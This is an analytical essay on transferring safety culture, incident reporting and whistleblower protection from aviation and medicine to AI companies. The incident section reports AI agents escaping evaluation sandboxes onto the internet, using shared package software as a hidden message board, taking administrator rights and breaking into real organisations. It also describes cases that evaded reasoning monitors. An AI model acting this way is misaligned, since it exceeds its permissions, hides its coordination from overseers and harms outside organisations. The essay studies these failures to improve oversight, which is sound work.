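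Regulation also supported some of the successes. England required hospitals to report certain infections years before Matching Michigan began. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what researchers have borrowed from nuclear power, mentions several obstacles to copying a nuclear or aviation regulator for AI: models are hard to see into, technology companies control them, much of the information is sensitive, and it may be unclear what "safe" means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that few organisations are qualified to audit frontier developers, though it cites the growth of independent product-testing laboratories as a sign that enough demand can create qualified auditors.

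### The sceptics and the routine work

Much of the debate about whether findings carry over has concerned high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Researchers first studied them in air traffic control, at a nuclear plant and on an aircraft carrier. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned the findings into a set of principles, including a preoccupation with failure, which means staff treat small anomalies as warnings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that this attitude suits research on AI safety. That may well be right, but the argument rests on a resemblance between two sets of ideals, without a case of anyone trying them at an AI company and measuring the results.

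David Manheim, who has written about safety culture in AI, thinks culture matters a great deal because audits and rules turn into box-ticking without it. But he doubts that AI companies can build it in the usual way. Other industries reinforce safety through routines for present hazards, such as checklists and drills. Manheim argues that most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people, so few routines address them directly and staff seldom have the experiences that would keep them careful. People in AI also disagree about what the risks are. In place of routines, he suggests audits, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and systematic analysis of future risks.

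In an online debate about whether AI companies should imitate high-reliability organisations, one participant argued that aviation and medicine can rely on checklists because people there understand the work well enough to know what belongs on them, whereas researchers at an AI company mostly don't. On this view, a badly chosen checklist could leave a company worse off than having none. If the company adopts burdensome practices that don't fit its work, or can't rehearse the failures they should prevent, staff will go through the motions, then start cutting corners, and come to see that as normal when nothing bad happens. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which NASA launched a space shuttle despite engineers' warnings about the cold.

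Ontario's experience with the surgical checklist supports part of this. It is less clear that empty rituals make people careless about the rules that matter. Another participant described a high-containment virus laboratory where, according to his wife, highly trained staff put off replacing the filters in their protective suits. The rules on filters fitted the hazard well, so a good fit is not enough to keep people following a procedure, though it is probably necessary.

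The participant who warned about empty symbols still expected blame-free reporting of mistakes to carry over, along with some lessons from crew resource management, which trains junior aircrew to challenge a captain. This is reasonable because both practices address people's fear of their superiors, which can exist at an AI company even if the company understands little about its models.

The sceptics are describing research, but an AI company also does plenty of routine work. Engineers set up test environments, change who can read which files and prepare models for launch. Much of this work has correct steps that someone can write down beforehand, such as closing the network connection or removing a former employee's access. Launch approval combines routine work with research. A checklist can show whether the required tests were finished, but whether those tests would have revealed a new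 danger remains a research question.

Software companies have adopted this kind of discipline before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper about what AI developers have failed to learn from past disasters, gives the example of site reliability engineering, the practice that keeps large internet services running. A team might promise that its service will be available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is its error budget. If outages use up the budget, the team delays new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can often overrule this, but the practice deliberately makes that difficult and requires them to hold a review afterwards. Some of the people who developed the approach at Google informally questioned colleagues who had worked in safety-critical industries and found that those industries shared some of its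 habits, including rehearsing for disasters and studying failures.

This is good evidence that software engineers can work under such rules. But a company notices an outage within minutes, can measure it exactly and loses money while it lasts. Kroll and colleagues recognise that not all failures are like this, and think that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment has to come from outside pressure such as regulation. An error budget should therefore transfer fairly easily to escape attempts that a company records, and much less easily to harm that people outside the company suffer months later.

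Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is so new that traditional ideas of safety no longer apply. Their argument is persuasive for rushed schedules and suppressed bad news, which contributed to disasters in very different industries, but less so for AI agents, which unlike a reactor may look for ways around the people controlling them. Computer security is a closer precedent for containing agents because its specialists already assume an opponent who will study each defence, and an AI company might learn more from them than from a refinery.

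Culture change may also take too long. Genesis, the hospital group that reported no serious safety events, took about nine years to get there. The author who opened the online debate used that example to argue that any company expecting to build far more capable AI within a decade should start changing its organisation now. One hospital group's experience shows only that such change can be slow, but that is a reason not to count on a culture programme to make next year's models safe.

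### Culture is not something to install

Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture like an operating system that an engineer can install. Culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power, and it affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but it does not carry out those actions. They write that a culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but that this depends on the organisation having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

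An intervention can be in place while one of its supporting factors is missing, as with the class sizes in California. Another example is the official critic, someone whose job is to argue against the group. Experiments on team decisions have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when the others regard the dissent as a formality.

The same objection applies to many claims that AI companies should adopt the safety culture of aviation or nuclear power. In the transport formula, x has to be something that people can do in both places. A company can introduce a checklist or appoint an independent reviewer, but it cannot introduce "aviation's safety culture" in that sense, so there is no treatment effect to carry over. Culture fits better among the conditions, z, that determine whether the checklist or the reviewer has any effect.

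Kroll and colleagues support their warning mostly with accounts of organisations that ended in disaster. They do not compare these with similar organisations that had the same faults and avoided disaster, so the paper cannot show how much each fault raised the risk. Their warning also does not imply that a company cannot deliberately change its culture. They accept that some team training has substantially improved safety by helping people get past hierarchy and rigid roles, and the consultant in England's transformed unit did much the same.

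## What did the incidents of 2026 show about how AI companies manage hazards?

In the first seven months of 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computer systems. Most of these break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer gives a model a hacking task inside a sealed environment and turns off its usual safeguards to see what it can do. Several of the companies have since published accounts of what their staff knew and when. These accounts are better evidence of a company's habits than a resignation essay or a staff survey because they record decisions people made before they knew the outcome, though the companies wrote most of the accounts themselves.

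### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the behaviour behind the attack began in May. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving messages for one another in shared software that staff had provided for installing packages. By late May, some agents had reached the internet, which they should not have been able to access. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the report mentions no action that followed.

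On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious traffic. On-call staff traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym and saw that its agents were using the shared software as a message board and a route through the network. They advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the software, and responders discovered only then that agents had held administrator rights over it since 26 June. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

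OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The people who responded on 27 June had known about it for more than a week, and the other team had known since May.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert went off, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating that alert, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The attack on OpenAI's systems had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI found its connection to the break-in partly by luck.

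OpenAI says it is now defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can decide to halt the work, which suggests that these definitions had been missing. It also expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

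Nobody had removed the impossible tasks either. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI says it checked for impossible tasks during its investigation after the attack.

### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by its own model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after seeing signs that models had reached the internet. By the next day they had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, the earliest from April. In the worst case, Claude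 got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

All three cases involved evaluations built by Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several leading developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. It blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had known about. It conceded that checking the connections beforehand, watching the runs live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have exposed the problem.

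In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct set-up of the test environment. This is more surprising because in April it had begun a company-wide security drive and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The drive tightened access to model weights and customer data but missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic now asks firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it live.

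### One contractor and four developers

Meta said in early August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service during testing. The Information reported that the model had also altered that company's internal environment. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Irregular attributed the incident to the same fault in its evaluation environment that Anthropic had disclosed. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged a break-in through Irregular's environment, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

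Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during Irregular's tests in May. Irregular told Google at the end of July, and Google confirmed the break-ins publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying The Guardian, reports that Google said it had stayed quiet because the models had done the companies no damage. Google also said that it had made sure the three companies were informed, and that Gemini stopped each time it realised a target was real.

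Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers had invented a company for one scenario without realising that the name matched a real web domain. They normally check for this, but the check missed a little-known site. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run, since anyone can register a new domain at any time. It typically had to finish its evaluations within 48 to 72 hours. This is the clearest sign of production pressure in any of these accounts, although Irregular does not blame the deadline for the mistake.

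Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic wrote that its three cases involved three different scenarios and later found a fourth case. Some of the difference may come from how each company counts incidents, but Irregular and its customers have not published a common account of what went wrong.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. It is unclear from these dates whether staff spent the time in between checking the facts or deciding whether to tell anyone.

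The delay was at least ten days and could have been almost six weeks. OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it connected its agents to the attack on the company. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent. In its 26 August report, OpenAI had also promised to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties. In the week that Australia was told, OpenAI was asking the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

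### What accident research would recognise

Much of this was familiar from other industries. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner studied British accident inquiries and described an "incubation period" before many disasters, when warning signs accumulate but no one puts them together. This happens because different people know about different signs, or because the signs contradict what everyone believes about the hazard. OpenAI's record from May to July fits this description closely. Several weeks of odd behaviour without visible harm can also lead to normalization of deviance, though OpenAI's account does not show whether staff had become used to the behaviour or misjudged it.

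Two companies could have caught the open connection at Irregular, but each may have thought the other had checked. A similar gap in oversight preceded the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida in 1996, which killed all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed oxygen generators without their safety caps and labelled them as empty, and they started a fire in the hold. US investigators blamed both the contractor and the airline, which had failed to oversee the contractor's work. Anthropic took a similar view of its own role, writing that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

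Late disclosure deprives other companies of a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The plant was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but the company had not sent them by March 1979, when much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

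| Incident | Access | Developer knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Public on 9 September |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | Affected organisations on 27 July, public on 30 July |
| Google | May | End of July | Public on 18 September, after a newspaper report |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | August | Australian government on 10 September |
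| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July |

Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone knew there was a problem. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, while models from other companies also got out through Irregular's evaluations. If someone had found the open connection in January and told the other customers, the later break-ins might not have happened. After OpenAI spoke publicly about Hugging Face, Anthropic found its own cases within three days, and Irregular notified Google after about a week. Google's silence until September did less harm, because the fault was already public and Irregular had fixed it, but it kept other developers from learning that Gemini had been involved and, by Google's account, had stopped.

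### Would any safety culture have caught them?

A defender of the companies could argue, with some support from OpenAI's record, that these were new technical problems that no culture would have caught. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared software, and the company calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood. Few security teams would have planned for hundreds of test agents cooperating without instructions.

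Problems are also hard to spot in hacking tests. Irregular points out that the logs are full of attacks, because attacking is the task, and that the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic found that its monitors of Claude's reasoning would have missed its most worrying case, because that reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

But novelty explains little about Irregular's cases, since an engineer could have found the open connection before the first run by trying to load a web page from inside the environment. It also doesn't explain what happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were using a message board to get around the network. Stopping that one evaluation might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents responsible came from later runs. OpenAI would have had a much better chance of preventing it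 if, before restarting on 7 July, it had worked out why agents were writing to each other.

OpenAI had already been monitoring the written reasoning of models doing internal coding work, but it did much less of this in research. It estimates that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI made it after studying the attack, but deciding where to use existing monitoring is more a question of priorities than of technology.

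Hindsight makes these decisions look worse than they were. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something ended overestimate how predictable it was. The staff on call in June had probably seen other alarming alerts from hacking tests that turned out to be harmless. It is hard to judge how unreasonable their advice was without knowing how many. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs, while OpenAI wrote more mildly that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

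Both OpenAI and Anthropic protected their released products better than their tests. Anthropic wrote that a test range may look low-risk because all its targets are fictional. Shared assumptions about where danger lies are part of safety culture, and this one affected where both companies put their safeguards. A company with a different assumption would probably have checked Irregular's connections, though it could still have lost control of the Hugging Face agents.

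### Is looking for trouble a sign of a healthy culture?

Anthropic searched its records before any victim complained, and the organisations it reached had noticed nothing, so it could easily have kept quiet. In August, while gathering transcripts for a METR review, staff found the January case, which the first search had missed. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

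Anthropic's July account presented the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The company withdrew that reading in September, after further tests suggested that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. The first reading was favorable to Anthropic and distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's, so a company interested only in its reputation would have had little reason to correct it six weeks later. The correction is good evidence that at least some of the investigators could publish unwelcome results.

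Anthropic's search is weaker evidence about its culture before July. The search followed a rival's public embarrassment, and other customers of Irregular might have revealed the fault first. Searching after an accident is also weaker evidence of a safety culture than routinely checking beforehand, which neither company did for outside evaluations. At Anthropic, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the company thinks such flaws may have contributed to the incidents. Its April security drive had caught many other problems, so it was hardly careless, but people there had grown used to dismissing this kind of warning.

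OpenAI deserves some credit too, for publishing a detailed report and inviting outside investigators, whom it brought back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. Google's case is harder to judge. It made sure the affected companies knew, and it may have had no duty to do more. But a break-in that does no damage is close to a near miss, and if every developer told the public only about incidents that caused damage, most of the industry's early warnings would stay private.

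Disclosure also makes honest companies look worse. Anthropic appears in the table twice because it searched hardest for incidents, just as an English intensive care unit that counted its infections carefully could seem more dangerous than one that did not. The number of known incidents is therefore not a reliable way to rank the developers.

### What outsiders cannot see

The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed that a model was inside their systems, so a lack of complaints from victims is weak evidence that break-ins are rare. Irregular refused to tell The Record whether other customers were affected, and its later findings did not include the total number of incidents. Anthropic's own scan missed a case because its tools could detect only what they were set up to look for. Other developers may have had similar incidents and not searched for them.

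The investigators' freedom was also limited. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions. But they wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked on the forum LessWrong for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

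Crash investigators also interview the people involved, and would want to know why the staff on call on 27 June let the evaluation continue. The staff may have been afraid of delaying a colleague's work, or they may never have seen stopping as a realistic option, and the two problems need different remedies. OpenAI's report describes the decision but not the reasons for it. METR and Redwood studied why the agents behaved as they did, but did not review OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes.

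## Would better reporting and protection for dissent work at AI companies?

One OpenAI team saw warning signs in May 2026 that had still not reached the leaders responsible for incident response by early July. Warnings can fail to get through because staff are afraid to pass them on, don't know whom to tell, or tell someone who does nothing. Aviation has a reporting system that handles the first two problems well but helps less when managers ignore a warning.

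### How aviation's reporting system works

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines, according to slides by NASA (2021).

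The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union said reports could not go to the FAA, presumably because the FAA could suspend pilots' licences. The union proposed NASA, which does aviation research but does not punish pilots. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on strong immunity for people who reported. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

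Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their mistakes, or hazards they have seen, to NASA on a form with their name on a strip at the top. Analysts with long flying experience read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They remove the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify someone, then return the strip as proof of filing and destroy the original report, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

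A pilot can use the strip to claim immunity from penalties. The FAA can still record a violation it learns about from another source, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with a recent violation cannot use it. The FAA also promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

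NASA then sends what it has learned back to the industry. According to its *Program Briefing*, it alerts whoever can fix a hazard, publishes a newsletter called CALLBACK and keeps a public database of reports. The FAA pays for most of this, but NASA funds the director, which NASA (2016) says protects the system's independence.

By May 2017 the system had received over 1.3 million reports, according to NASA (2017). The FAA had received almost no reports, which is good evidence that people will report to a neutral body when they won't report to a regulator. It is hard to say whether the new recipient or the change in the strength of the immunity mattered more, because both changed at about the same time. It is also hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't show this, because it rises with trust as well as with danger.

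### What a company could copy alone

Many airlines run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, which, like NASA's, offer some protection to staff who report. Representatives of the airline, the union and the FAA typically review the reports together, so even an internal scheme includes people the airline does not employ.

An AI company could set up the internal part of such a scheme quickly.

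| Part of the system | What an AI company could do alone | What needs an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient | Give the job to staff who do not answer to research managers | Someone the company neither pays nor supervises |
| Removing identities | Promise not to trace reports, while still holding the logs and devices that could do so | Keeping names where the company cannot reach them |
| Immunity | Waive its own discipline for honest mistakes | Enforcing that waiver if the company breaks its promise |
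| Feedback | Tell its own staff what it learned and changed | Warning other developers |

Immunity for people who report problems would have to work differently at AI companies than in aviation. Pilots feared the regulator, but AI researchers are more likely to fear their employer, who can fire them and, in some cases, take away their claim to shares. A government promise not to fine them would therefore offer little protection. The promise has to bind the company and cover reports about the company's own decisions.

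Anonymity would also be harder to protect at an AI company. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity by leaving out the airline and the date, because many thousands of pilots could have filed the report. At an AI company, only five people might have been able to report that test agents were using a message board, and their manager would know who they are. The outside recipient would have to withhold some details or combine several reports before passing them on, which could delay a warning.

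### Teaching people to speak up

Programmes that teach staff to speak up could reduce fear even without an outside recipient for reports. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O’Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reviewed evaluations of 14 programmes meant to improve speaking up or psychological safety, the shared belief that team members can take risks such as admitting a mistake. The review covered only healthcare, and the results were mixed.

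In two of the studies, anaesthetists learned techniques for challenging colleagues and practised them in simulated operations. One group improved and the other showed no significant change. In the second study, only a quarter of participants challenged a fellow anaesthetist. Another programme showed nurses videos of senior staff saying they expected nurses to speak up, then had the nurses discuss what stopped them. The nurses' survey scores and their own reports of what they had done improved, while a control group's did not. A similar programme for new doctors used videos of experienced physicians describing their own struggles to speak up as trainees. The doctors were no better at speaking up in a later practical test.

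Most studies measured only what staff said about themselves, and the objective measures are hard to interpret. After one course, near misses and serious events needing a full investigation fell markedly. After another, staff reports of concerns about colleagues' conduct rose over three years. The researchers interpreted both changes as improvements, which they may have been, but the fall in serious events could also mean that people had stopped reporting them.

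O'Donovan and McAuliffe concluded that deeply rooted habits of silence are hard to change through education alone, and they recommended visible support from leaders and work across the whole organisation. A course at an AI company would therefore be a weak remedy by itself, particularly if staff have seen colleagues suffer for speaking up. The review also describes a study of anaesthesia teams discussing a simulated emergency, in which teams felt less safe when the leader made negative judgements about performance. AI companies could easily apply this finding by having managers who review an incident ask what people saw before saying who got it wrong.

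### Gag clauses and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He believed this would cost him nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Even if that is true, the threat of losing shares can keep people from speaking out.

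OpenAI had also made it hard for employees to speak to its board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, citing The Washington Post, reports that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators looking into the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in late 2023.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using gag clauses on risk-related criticism, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. The last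 request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers and reported that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Publishing a policy lets outsiders hold a company to its promises, but it doesn't show whether staff believe those promises.

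Some AI developers' contracts still contain gag clauses. In October 2026, researchers leaving Google DeepMind in London revealed a contract term that barred them from criticising Google for life. Google told staff that it would not enforce the term against people who leave. It removed the lifelong part for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law already voids any term that would stop a legally protected disclosure, but an engineer who is unsure whether her warning qualifies may stay silent rather than risk a court case.

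### What California's law protects

California became the first US state to write whistleblower rules for frontier AI with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids a developer to gag or punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

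LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects all employees when they report violations of it, but only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though LawAI notes that the boundary of this group is unclear. An engineer who maintains the shared software from which OpenAI's agents escaped might not know whether she is covered. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

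Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and tell them every month what the company has done about their report. Officers and directors must see summaries at least quarterly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that an officer accused in a report does not receive its summary. These duties address managers who fail to act on warnings, a problem that NASA's system mostly does not address.

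Still, the law fits the incidents of 2026 badly. For the law to protect someone at OpenAI who reported the agents' message board in June, that person would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a catastrophic danger or that OpenAI had broken the act. Few people would have felt sure of either. The monthly update would also have come too late, because the attack on Hugging Face began four days after OpenAI restarted its evaluations.

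Other governments had begun to act by late 2026. In September, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

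### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. All three had worked to keep the reasoning that models write down before they act readable to people, and worried that new designs would hide more of it. In August, Balesni and others proposed that companies agree to avoid such designs. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who later helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that he removed company secrets first.

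On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this kind. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The leaders denied that raising safety concerns played any part and said the company has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

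The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company told him only verbally, and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to see models' reasoning. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

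Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, told his listeners that the different reasons looked like pretexts. They fit that explanation, but they would also fit an honest leak investigation that found a different breach by each person. Balesni later said that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation after a hard summer. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether OpenAI has evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it was protecting, or whether the researchers are right that there is none.

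The effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But people who can't tell what conduct led to a dismissal will probably avoid anything that resembles it, including talking to auditors, which was part of Korbak's job. Staff might reasonably conclude only that they should stop using Signal, which would be good if the company gave them an approved channel and written rules for using it. Korbak has asked for such rules.

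Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns before the dismissals. According to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that employees had warned executives about security and model monitoring before some of the agents escaped. If so, more willingness among staff to speak up would not have been enough, because the executives had already heard the warnings.

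### Keeping secrets and hearing warnings

OpenAI has good reasons to be strict about secrecy. Stealing the details of how a model works would make the model easier to copy, and in September police arrested a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms. Secrecy can also serve safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people cannot monitor, and a leaked design could help start one.

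Some warnings are about information the company wants to keep secret. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access close to an employee's, but it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. An Anthropic researcher who thought a new architecture made the model's reasoning harder to read could not fully explain the worry to METR. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed sending information about risks, including near misses, to government, other developers and independent experts, but design details only to government. They admit that the two categories overlap heavily.

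A workable design would allow staff to report anything to at least one outside recipient. This could be a small office with security clearance and its own secure devices, so that staff don't have to use personal phones. A public body that tests technology without punishing companies, such as the US standards agency NIST, would be closer to NASA's role than a regulator would. Each developer would agree in advance that sending material to this office never breaches confidentiality, so employees wouldn't have to judge for themselves whether a report contains a trade secret.

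The protection should be limited, as it is in aviation. It would cover honest mistakes and good-faith warnings but not leaks to rivals or journalists, which the company could still investigate. Employees who filed reports would keep a dated receipt. If the company later dismissed one of them, it would have to show the office its evidence that the report was not the reason. In October, OpenAI could have done this without publishing anything.

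Deadlines should depend on whether the hazard is still active. If agents are reaching the internet, the office should take no more than an hour to phone someone with authority to halt the work, and the company should answer in writing within a day. For slower problems, such as a plan to adopt a less readable design, two weeks might be enough. After a missed deadline, the report would go to a named board member. These figures are suggestions, but California's monthly update is too slow for urgent cases.

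The office would record each report, the company's response and the response time, with names removed. Auditors could read the whole record, and other developers could receive warnings drawn from it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute information should receive any, which gives developers a reason to take part.

Such an office would hold secrets from every developer, making it an attractive target for spies, so it should store as little as possible. It also couldn't force a company to act. And it would be better suited to reports of particular hazards than to complaints like David Robinson's, who resigned from OpenAI over its whole approach to safety.

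## Do training, leadership messages and outside safety experts change how researchers work?

An office that receives warnings can only help if staff notice hazards and think them worth reporting. To make staff more alert, companies usually train them, have leaders talk about safety or hire people who already know the subject. Researchers have run good experiments on training and leadership messages in other industries, but the case for hiring experts depends mostly on argument.

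### Awareness training

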